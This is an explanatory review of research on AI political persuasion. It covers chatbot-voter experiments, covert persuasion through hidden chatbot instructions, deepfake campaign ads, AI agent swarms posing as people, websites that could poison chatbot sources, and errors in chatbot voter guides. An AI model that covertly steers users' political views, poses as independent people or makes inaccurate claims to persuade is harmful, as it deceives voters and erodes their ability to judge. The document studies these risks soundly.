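Opinions of candidates are harder to change than opinions on policies, particularly in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates. The experiments took place before the American presidential election of 2024 and before two elections in 2025, Canada's federal election and Poland's presidential one.

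In the American experiment, an AI that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the AI moved people who opposed its candidate about 10 points towards that candidate. As with campaign ads, voters were hardest to persuade where they had already heard most of the arguments.

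*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* describes these effects as larger than those of traditional video ads. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later. In a fourth experiment, conversations also had a large effect on how Massachusetts residents viewed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, an issue on which few people would have had settled partisan views.

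The AIs argued mostly with factual claims. In all three countries, models that supported the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told them to be truthful. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know". A voter who consulted one AI from each side would therefore get one briefing that was less reliable than the other, and could not tell which from their tone.

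The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and no rival campaign replied during the conversation. A chatbot that both parties could use might have much less effect on the result.

### AI against debating champions

Human campaigners can also argue back and forth with voters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with increasingly skilled people, including selected laypeople and competitive debaters, to test whether humans can do this as well as an AI. All of them argued by text about the same ten British policies, which the debaters chose. The debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The best performers among the selected laypeople and the debaters could win £1,000.

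| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 16 hours of paid research and 7 hours of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

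The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They learned to make about 50% more factual claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Among people who initially opposed the position they heard, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a human.

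The AI won largely because it wrote more and wrote faster. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to about 50 words and delayed its replies by about a minute and a half, it did only as well as the coached debaters, so its arguments were apparently no better than theirs, word for word. The result may not carry over to a spoken debate, where speaking speed limits how much anyone can say.

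The AI's lead over humans was larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). People who know less can get more new facts from an AI, and they can check fewer of them.

### From opinions to actions

A campaign wants votes, money and volunteers, and changing someone's opinion may produce none of these. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, AIs asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The researchers counted a signature only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people in two experiments.

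Conversations with the AI raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave about eight pence more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition. However, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight versions in the second. With so few versions to compare, a moderate correlation could have gone unnoticed.

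Better evidence of a difference comes from telling the AI to provide facts about the issue. This strategy was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at producing signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. An AI that could combine all the strategies, such as asking people to plan when they would act or to imagine regretting not acting, raised signatures by 23.7 points.

Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from those who already had. People who sign a petition they already agree with are not showing a failure of judgement, and may even be acting on their own aims. But campaigns can benefit from using AI to prompt those signatures, and this benefit would not show up in an experiment that measured only opinions. Working America's canvassers similarly raised turnout when they could not change votes.

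### Talking people out of false beliefs

The same technique can correct mistakes. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. An AI then tried to persuade them that the theory was false, using counterevidence chosen to answer their reasons. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. This was surprising because many psychologists had thought that conspiracy theories met emotional or social needs that evidence could not satisfy.

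Researchers have since repeated the experiment with beliefs closer to people's political identities. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. A conversation that addressed each person's own claim reduced their confidence in it more than a statement that the claim was wrong, and the strongest believers changed most. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that an AI also substantially reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories among 1,224 Americans who endorsed one.

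AI's average effect on conspiracy belief now looks smaller than in the original experiments, which reported effects of 0.79 and 1.15 SD. In November 2026, Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg launched the AI Trials Observatory, a continually updated review of trials of how AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports that the Observatory's average reduction in conspiracy belief is 0.45 SD over nine trials. That would move a typical believer from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 33rd. Even a reduction of 0.45 SD is large compared with the effects of most fact-checks.

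To find out why the conversations work, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed possible causes one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. Conversations still reduced belief when:

- the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds
- they presented the exchange as a debate
- they told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them
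- its replies were about half as long
- participants read a single message that answered their reasons, with no conversation at all.

The effect shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments, so people weren't simply responding to a polite or persistent listener. They weren't deferring to a machine either, since *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that an AI was equally persuasive when the researchers presented it as a human expert.

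The success of a single message seems to conflict with the British finding that conversation works much better than text. This is probably because the British messages were the same for everyone, whereas each conspiracy believer read a reply to their own reasons. Someone who thinks that jet fuel could not have brought down the Twin Towers needs an answer about steel, which a general defence of the official account may not include.

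These results count against the strongest theories of motivated reasoning, in which people hold such beliefs because they want to and will reject any evidence against them. Many believers may never have heard a good reply to their particular argument, because few of their friends would know one. However, everyone in these experiments had agreed to take a paid survey and explained in writing to an AI why they held their beliefs. The people Williams describes, who seek out rationalisations for what they want to believe, might refuse to start such a conversation.

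### Facts that listeners cannot check

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested whether it is much harder for an AI to persuade people of a falsehood than of the truth, as it should be if people give up false beliefs because they recognise the truth. AIs argued both for and against conspiracy theories. They could raise belief as well as lower it, and truth had no consistent advantage.

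Truth did gain an advantage when the researchers restricted the AI to accurate claims, which made its case for the conspiracy theories much weaker. This protection came from the restriction on the AI rather than from listeners' own judgment. A company can build the same restriction into its chatbot, but a propagandist who runs his own model can leave it out.

People respond to reasons, since an AI persuades them much less when it doesn't use facts. This fits the view of Mercier and his colleagues that listeners demand arguments before changing their minds. But people seem unable to tell which of the AI's claims are true. In the British study, a model instructed to invent information was not noticeably less persuasive. That test was weak, because the instruction added few false claims, but the conspiracy experiments suggest the same thing.

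Checking every claim in a nine-minute conversation would take most people hours. A listener who cannot check may instead assume that a case supported by many facts is probably a good one. This assumption made sense when facts took effort to collect. For example, suppose a human campaigner can produce ten relevant facts 60% of the time if his policy is good and 20% of the time if it is bad. A voter who starts out thinking the policy is equally likely to be good or bad should, after hearing ten facts, raise her estimate of the chance that it is good from 50% to 75%.

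An AI can produce ten facts in support of almost any policy. If it does so for 98% of good policies and 95% of bad ones, the voter should raise her estimate that the policy is good only from 50% to 51%. If she treats the AI like the human campaigner, she will raise it to 75%, which is far too confident. This is a mistake even if all ten facts are true, because the AI has chosen them from a much larger number of facts, as the news service did when it reported only victories.

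The content of the facts can still help a voter. If a skilled advocate with access to most published research can offer only weak evidence for a policy, she has good reason to doubt the policy. But to notice that the evidence is weak, she must already know what strong evidence on the subject would look like.

People also seem less aware of how little they know once an AI offers an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions that they could decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With the AI available, participants almost stopped saying they didn't know. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without it, but were nearly twice as confident.

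Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones made participants consult the AI less and answer more accurately, as Caplan would expect. Even then, they admitted ignorance far less often than people who had no AI. Voting offers no such reward, so the results without payment are probably more relevant to politics. But the experiments used only questions that the AI got wrong, and following a usually reliable adviser often works better than relying only on one's own judgment.

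### A short warning about persuasive AI

Voters might judge an AI's arguments better if they knew that someone can instruct it to argue for one side. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a few sentences warning that language models make honest mistakes, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then talked with an AI that argued against their view or, if they had no clear view, for a side chosen at random. In one experiment 1,992 Americans discussed housing with GPT-4.1, and in the other 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5.

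The warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The reduction was about two points on a 100-point scale. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would take, but this did not measurably reduce the change any further.

The true reduction in persuasion may be larger than 48%. People who give extreme answers tend to give milder ones when asked again, and the AI was usually arguing in that direction, so some of the measured change may not be persuasion. For example, if unwarned people move 8 points and warned people move 5, the total change falls by 38%. But if 2 points of each group's change are this ordinary drift, persuasion falls from 6 points to 3, or by 50%.

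The AI's reduced influence does not show that the warning improved people's judgement, because doubting everything the AI said would have had the same effect. Orchinik and Rand point out that participants' trust in AI in general did not fall significantly, which suggests that they had not become suspicious of every chatbot. But they could still have rejected true and relevant facts from the chatbot they were talking to.

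The housing experiment partly tests whether the warning helped people tell good reasons from bad, because the AI used facts with some participants and emotional appeals with others. A warning that did so should have protected people more against the emotional appeals. Orchinik and Rand found no significant differences in the warning's effect across topics and styles of argument, although they could easily have missed a modest one.

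The researchers did not test whether the warning also weakens accurate persuasion, and they say future research should. Suppose an honest AI lowers belief in a conspiracy theory by 12 points, a dishonest one raises it by 12, and a warning halves both effects. The warning would then help voters who meet the dishonest AI as much as it harms those who meet the honest one, so whether to show it would depend on which AI voters meet more often.

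Some indirect evidence suggests that accurate persuasion would still work after a warning. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI intended to change their minds did not make its arguments against conspiracy theories less persuasive. But that notice disclosed only the AI's aim, while Orchinik and Rand warned people that the AI's information might be biased. The topics differ too. Evidence can settle whether a voting machine switched votes, but reasonable people can hear all the evidence on housing density and still disagree. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently when the dispute is about facts.

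### The cost of using an AI openly

A campaign may lose goodwill by using a chatbot, even a persuasive one. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described campaign contact to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. The contact came from either a human or an AI, and its stated purpose was either to inform or to persuade. People in both countries considered contact from an AI less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. They also expected less benefit from it, trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid its future campaigns. Contact that was openly meant to persuade had similar effects.

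Participants only imagined these conversations, so the experiment does not show how they would behave if a chatbot contacted them. A voter could also resent a campaign for using a chatbot and still be persuaded. In the experiment on policy arguments described earlier, people who knew that an AI had written a message found it as persuasive as others did.

A campaign could avoid the resentment by hiding the persuasion inside an ordinary assistant, but it would struggle to raise the subject often enough. When Velez and colleagues tried this for eight weeks, opinions moved by only 0.034 standard deviations.

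## AI in everyday use and in the elections of 2024 to 2026

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed because the claims were out of place. A company that wanted to influence an election could instruct its chatbot to raise a subject only when it fitted the conversation. Velez and colleagues tested how well this would work.

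### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The researchers built a chatbot that could search the web and ran on the models DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants used the chatbot normally for four weeks, and then the researchers randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when there was a natural opening in a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

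Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. American politicians rarely discuss it, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs, money and AI. The researchers also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. The table compares each kind of persuasion with no persuasion. For the imagined vote, the researchers counted support for the basic income payment as a vote in favour and any other answer as a vote against.

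| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in an imagined vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Increase in the impression that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

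Eight weeks of covert persuasion therefore moved people about as far as one of the campaign ads that Coppock and colleagues tested in 2016. The effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a margin of error from zero to 0.069 SD. For the imagined vote, the true effect could be between a loss of 1.6 points and a gain of 3.7. The researchers also asked about basic income in seven weekly surveys and found no clear effect in any.

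### Why rare openings are only part of the reason

The chatbot had few opportunities to raise basic income and did so in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested economic topics to every participant's home page. 40% of the covert group still never encountered the subject.

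The 0.034 SD is an intent-to-treat effect, so Velez and colleagues also estimated the effect on the people the chatbot reached. Among people who completed the final survey, the hidden instructions raised by 51 percentage points the share who had heard the chatbot argue for its assigned side. If the instructions could change opinions only through such conversations, the effect on the people they reached was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.067 SD (the researchers report 0.068, from unrounded numbers).

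The covert chatbot rarely got an opening, but it must also have been much less persuasive when it did get one. If rare openings were the only problem, the people it reached would have moved by about 0.36 SD, like those who had the open conversation. The average for the whole covert group would then have been about 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 SD, which is five times what the researchers found.

One likely reason is that the chatbot said less about basic income in a covert conversation, a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open one. Users also have little reason to object to a passing remark in a conversation about household budgets, so the chatbot gets little chance to answer objections. The third of participants whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings for persuasion had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but they were no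 more persuaded.

Timing may also have mattered, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while a covert remark might have been weeks old by the time they measured its effect. Among people who had an opening in the day before the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, about twice the overall figure. People who happened to discuss money that day may differ from the others, so this is only weak evidence that the effect fades.

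The models were persuasive enough. In a separate survey experiment, an ordinary persuasive conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. Before the main experiment, the researchers also paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was secretly instructed to present either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 SD more, and 0.10 SD of this remained three weeks later. A chatbot can therefore covertly persuade people once they are discussing the subject, and the main difficulty is getting them to discuss it.

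The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did. Each difference was about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, as if one person in eight had raised their rating by one point. The covert group was also slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it. Their vigilance was therefore weak, but a company that manipulated its customers could still lose some of them.

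The experiment covered a single policy on which few people had firm views, and Velez and colleagues expect covert persuasion to have even less effect in a prominent election. Unpaid users would probably have given the chatbot fewer chances to persuade them. But a determined company might persuade people more effectively than the researchers. It could train a model to persuade instead of only giving it instructions, or have it draw on biased sources. It could also reach people who had used the chatbot for years, whereas the participants had used theirs for four weeks and knew they might encounter persuasion.

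Even an effect of one percentage point could decide a close election, but few conversations with chatbots are about politics. In one week of September 2026, about 0.51% of Americans' conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in only about 0.01%. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could detect covert persuasion by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers. This would work even if no users noticed the persuasion.

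### Forecasts of an AI-driven flood

Experts began to predict what AI would do to elections before most of these results existed. In March 2023 the many signatories of an open letter asked whether people should "let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth". *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) quotes a warning from the same year of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and cites a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. People feared convincing fakes, arguments that no human could match, automated troll farms and messages tailored to each voter.

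Williams, who developed the theory of a market for rationalisations, argued early in 2024 that such fears were probably greatly overstated. He gave four reasons, and critics replied to most of them.

He first argued that online disinformation was not the root cause of the political problems people blamed on it. Most citizens who follow the news get it from mainstream media, and the minority who see a lot of false content mostly distrusted institutions already. The research on Twitter in 2016 supports him, as it found that false news and Russian posts reached a small group of users. Critics replied that people also get a large share of their news from social media. They added that the argument is less comforting than it sounds, since it implies that AI can do little damage partly because voters already choose without reliable information.

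Williams's second reason was that political persuasion is very hard. People reject messages that conflict with what they believe, and they drop a new belief if the sources they trust do not confirm it. Williams asked an acquaintance who was worried about AI whether it would trick her into voting for the Conservatives, a party she hated, and she saw his point. The anecdote shows only that committed opponents are hard to convert. Undecided voters are easier to move, and so are supporters who might stay at home. The later experiments in which an AI talked with voters also count against this reason, because a single conversation moved even people who opposed the AI's candidate. The eight-week experiment supports part of Williams's case, because it shows that persuasive conversations seldom arise unless someone arranges them.

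Williams's third reason was competition. Anyone can use AI to write articles, but an outlet needs an audience that trusts it, and its rivals benefit from exposing its mistakes. He noted that the median YouTube video has 40 views and no likes. Critics objected that someone who sees a story on Facebook has not chosen its source for its reputation. A propagandist can also avoid the competition by imitating a trusted source, as in Denter and Ginzburg's model of troll farms, or by getting a trusted source to publish a false story. The companies that make the leading chatbots do not face this obstacle because they already have a large audience.

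Finally, Williams argued that governments, large companies and mainstream media would have better AI than their challengers, and could use it to detect and answer false claims. Critics doubted that the lead would be large, and pointed out that good messages do not cancel bad ones if different people see them. Williams himself saw a danger that these powerful institutions would also use their advantage to entrench their own version of events and drown out dissent.

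This last reason holds only if deceivers are mostly outsiders. Better AI for established institutions would also have helped the sitting president who claimed that fraud decided the 2020 election, and the campaign arm of the Senate Republicans, which released the fake footage of Schumer.

### What happened in 2024

Nearly half the world's population could vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024. Simon and Altay conclude that the predicted effects of AI did not occur and that older influences mattered much more, including politicians' willingness to lie and break democratic norms.

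They attribute this mainly to the limits of persuasion in general. American campaigns and their allies spent more than $15 billion in the 2024 election cycle, although good studies keep finding that political advertising has small effects. One experiment sent ads to two million persuadable voters for eight months and changed turnout only slightly. Another removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 election. It found no effect on what they knew about politics, what they thought of the candidates or whether they voted.

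Simon and Altay also suggest that so many people expected worse because people tend to think others are more easily influenced by the media than they are themselves, a tendency psychologists call the third-person effect. Someone who is sure a deepfake would not change her own vote may still fear that it will change her neighbours' votes.

The 2024 elections support Williams's forecast, but they were a weak test of what AI can do. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American political advertising, detected less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in that year's campaigns. Campaigns and their allies spent about 300,000 times as much on everything else. So few AI-generated ads could not have had much effect, however persuasive they were. A modest effect of AI would also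 be hard to detect in a national result, because the economy, the candidates and many other things changed at the same time.

The general evidence on persuasion is therefore a better reason for doubt than the absence of a visible disaster. That evidence is strongest for ads, where AI produces a familiar kind of message more cheaply. It is weaker for conversations, because earlier campaigns could not hold a long, well-informed discussion with every voter who wanted one.

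Simon and Altay think that exaggerated warnings about AI are themselves harmful. The warnings can distract from problems such as obstacles to voting and the intimidation of election officials, and may make people less satisfied with democracy. People who expect fakes everywhere may also be more likely to believe a politician who calls a genuine recording fake.

### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

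American campaigns used AI far more in 2026. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, backed by about $20 million in spending. By 11 October, according to Rogelberg, it had found 220, backed by more than $137 million. These ads were still a small part of the campaign. The project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) reports that advertisers spent $463 million on Senate races alone in the two weeks to 11 October.

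Republican campaigns and groups made 81% of the AI ads and accounted for 88% of the spending on them. Their larger budgets do not explain this, since they accounted for only about 58% of the Senate spending in those two weeks. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, attributes the difference to Republicans' more favourable view of AI, which makes their voters less likely to object. In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republicans say they use AI because the ads are cheaper and easier to make than conventional ones.

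More than 70% of the AI ads did not disclose that they used AI. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the researchers find AI ads by looking for disclaimers, following news reports and watching for footage that looks artificial. Ads with a disclaimer are the easiest to find, so the ones the researchers miss are mostly undisclosed, and the true undisclosed share is probably higher. The method may also overstate the Republican share, because journalists write about provocative deepfakes, while realistic background scenes tend to go unnoticed.

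The $137 million includes ads that used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, so it does not measure deception. But campaigns also used AI to impersonate opponents. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reports that AI appeared almost exclusively in attack ads.

Several deepfakes targeted James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. In March the Senate Republicans' campaign arm, which had also made the Schumer ad, published footage of an AI-generated Talarico reading social media posts aloud. PolitiFact (2026) found that he had written the posts but that the footage was fake. His opponent, Ken Paxton, published an ad in which a fake Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented monologue on God and gender. A Republican group called Citizens for Sanity paid for a deepfake of Talarico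 singing a parody of "Favorite Things" in a dress.

A "made with AI" label would be accurate on all of these ads, but it would not help voters much, because it would not tell them which words were Talarico's. A voter may reasonably hold the posts against him, since he wrote them, but she should ignore the monologue, which he never gave. Few viewers would take the song for a real performance, and any effect it has would come from making him look ridiculous.

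Some campaign operatives told Axios that most voters can now spot fakes and may punish the campaigns that use them. The experiments on spotting AI-made clips give little support to the first claim. Ridout worries that voters will instead decide they cannot know what to believe, and so believe nothing.

Ten days before the vote, Dale Leal reported that the ads' effect on the election was not yet known. Campaigns advertise most where races are close, so comparing places with many AI ads to places with few would mix up the effect of the ads with the reasons for buying them. A campaign could measure the effect by randomly showing some voters an AI-made ad and others a conventional ad with the same message.

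The best guide for now is the earlier finding that deepfakes damage a politician about as much as ordinary attack ads do. If that still holds, AI mainly makes ads cheaper. This could matter more than it seems, because campaigns cannot predict which ads will work and have to test them. A campaign that can afford 50 versions instead of five has a better chance of finding an unusually persuasive one.

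### Foreign operations that use AI

Foreign propagandists also benefit when AI makes articles cheaper to produce. Wack and colleagues (2025) studied DCWeekly, the Russian-linked website that published the false story about the Ukrainian president's yachts. After the site began using AI, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. These findings do not show that more people read the site or changed their minds.

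The Iranian operatives whom OpenAI described in October 2026 had a better way to find an audience. They posed as journalists and published in legitimate outlets that already had readers. Avoiding unknown websites would not have protected those readers, because the stories appeared in outlets they had good reason to trust. Editors, rather than readers, were in a position to stop this by checking who had written the stories.

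Schroeder and colleagues warn of a further step, in which one operator controls a "swarm" of AI agents that pose as separate people. The agents could join online communities, remember past conversations, test which messages work and adjust to replies. Older troll farms often gave themselves away by posting the same text from many accounts, but this clue would disappear if each agent wrote in its own style.

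Such a swarm would exploit the weight that people rightly give to independent agreement. A voter who mistakes its agents for independent sources may become much more confident in a claim without any new evidence. The warning describes what the technology makes possible and does not measure its effects. A swarm would also have to get people's attention, the obstacle Williams emphasised.

Chatbots can also help people recognise propaganda. Reporters for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) put false foreign narratives to several chatbots, which debunked them about three-quarters of the time. Gemini traced one claim to a Russian campaign to deflect blame after a major military strike. An expert told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if three-quarters of a class got such answers right with an ordinary search engine. But people who ask a chatbot about a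 claim already have some doubt about it, and many people who see propaganda will never ask.

### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Many voters now get election information directly from chatbots. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up such information. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute found that about a third of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had sought advice from AI on how to vote in the 2024 general election, according to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

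These figures are compatible with the finding that only 0.51% of conversations with Claude concern elections. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have one about elections roughly every 20 weeks, so a large share of voters can consult a chatbot about an election even though each rarely does.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Mia Taylor, a voter in Los Angeles County, photographed her long ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined to answer. Taylor, a liberal Democrat, then asked it to find well-regarded progressive groups, and it linked to their voter guides. This is a sensible use of the shortcuts Lupia and McCubbins described, because she relied on the chatbot only to find groups whose aims she shared. She could check that a guide came from the group, which is much easier than checking a chatbot's own account of dozens of local candidates.

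Some voters would use a chatbot to judge other sources. In a poll by the newsletter Anchor Change and the Rainey Center, 43% of those who had used or might use AI for political information said they would use it to check facts, almost as many as the 44% who wanted summaries of the news.

Chatbots often get basic facts about elections wrong. Schaul and Duncan asked six of them to make voter guides for an address in every American county and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides. The chatbots did not identify the congressional district in 48% of the guides, and when they did, they were wrong 22% of the time, so about 41% of the guides gave the right district. Some guides also included Senate races that did not exist.

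ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest errors, but only because they usually did not name a district. Not answering has some value, since a voter with no answer may look up the official one. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ gave a wrong district for more than one address in five.

In response, Amazon said it had found the cause of the errors and paused Alexa's voter guides, and Microsoft said it was looking into the results. OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to partnerships with Democracy Works, which supplies official voting information. Google said its systems automatically check claims against trusted data. Most guides included a warning that they might contain mistakes, but it often appeared below a long, confident answer.

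Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that four chatbots made at least one factual error in nearly 36% of their answers about elections. Forum AI, the company that ran the test, also said 90% of the answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90% figure is harder to interpret because people disagree about what counts as bias.

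Before the election to the Welsh parliament in May 2026, BBC journalists posed as fictional voters and questioned five chatbots. CARE, a British charity, reports that all five described the new voting system accurately, but that several gave wrong or confusing answers to other questions. Some at first refused to say whom to vote for, but all eventually made a recommendation, so such refusals offer little protection against bias if a voter asks again.

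In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu reports that researchers studying whether AI's recommendations lean towards one side think it is too early for firm conclusions. They advise voters not to treat AI as a neutral source.

Chatbots seem to handle well-known falsehoods better than local facts, for which they have fewer reliable sources. A chatbot may find only a few pages about a county's ballot, some of them AI-generated. Schaul and Duncan traced one of ChatGPT's errors, about Burke County in Georgia, to a website that labelled much of its content as AI-generated. Its owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", was surprised that ChatGPT had cited the site, and he corrected the mistake.

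Someone could set up such a website to mislead voters. Velez and colleagues note growing concern about attempts to influence chatbots through their sources, though their experiment did not test this. This method would avoid the main obstacle to covert persuasion because the voter raises the subject herself. If she then asked a second chatbot to confirm the answer, it might rely on the same website, and she would mistake one false source for two independent ones.

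## Whether groups correct or multiply individual errors

A voter who trusts a false website changes only her own vote. An election adds up millions of votes, and if voters' mistakes favor different sides, most of them cancel out. The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 how strong this effect can be.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same chance of choosing correctly, this chance is above 50%, and one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

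If each voter is right 51% of the time, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74% of the time. On average about 511 of them vote correctly, ten more than the 501 they need, but luck typically shifts the count by 16 votes in either direction. With 100,001 voters, the average number of correct votes is about 1,000 more than they need, while luck typically shifts the count by only 158, so the majority is almost always right.

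This might answer Lippmann if voters' mistakes were independent, since voters who are each right only slightly more than half the time could still govern well together. But their mistakes rarely are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that even when a secret ballot keeps votes from influencing one another, voters can err together because they rely on the same evidence, such as a witness who seems honest but is lying. The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. There may be a correct answer about which party's plan would make health insurance cheaper, but perhaps not about how much people owe to strangers who are ill.

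### A deception that reaches everyone

Let q be the chance that a deception reaches the whole electorate before an election, and suppose it lowers every voter's chance of being right from 51% to 49%. The theorem then implies that a large electorate is almost always wrong when deceived and almost always right otherwise, so it errs in about a fraction q of elections. The table shows how often the majority is right if q is 20%.

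| Number of voters | No shared deception | Shared deception in 20% of elections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 50.6% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 64% |
| 100,001 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| 10 million | Almost 100% | 80% |

The deception reduces voters' average accuracy only from 51% to 50.6%. If 100,001 voters were each right 50.6% of the time but erred independently, their majority would still be right in more than 99.9% of elections. The large electorate's accuracy falls by 20 percentage points because its members err on the same occasions.

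Better education may therefore not help unless it counters the deception itself, because shared sources of error matter more than voters' average skill. If education raised voters' accuracy from 51% to 70% in ordinary elections but left it at 49% in elections where they were deceived, the large electorate would still err 20% of the time. Raising accuracy from 49% to 51% in the elections with deception would remove nearly all the errors.

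### A few chatbots for millions of voters

A shared source can decide elections even if most voters ignore it. Suppose 10% of voters follow one chatbot's advice, which is right 80% of the time, while everyone else is independently right 51% of the time. When the chatbot is wrong, only 51% of the other 90% vote correctly, which is 45.9% of all voters. The majority is therefore right only when the chatbot is, in 80% of elections, even though each follower is much more likely to be right than other voters are. If the followers were divided equally among ten chatbots that erred independently, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

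Real chatbots do not err independently. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The three models learn from much of the same web text and from similar human feedback, which could explain this. But outcomes that no one could have foreseen also raise the correlation. For example, two forecasters who gave every coin toss a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias.

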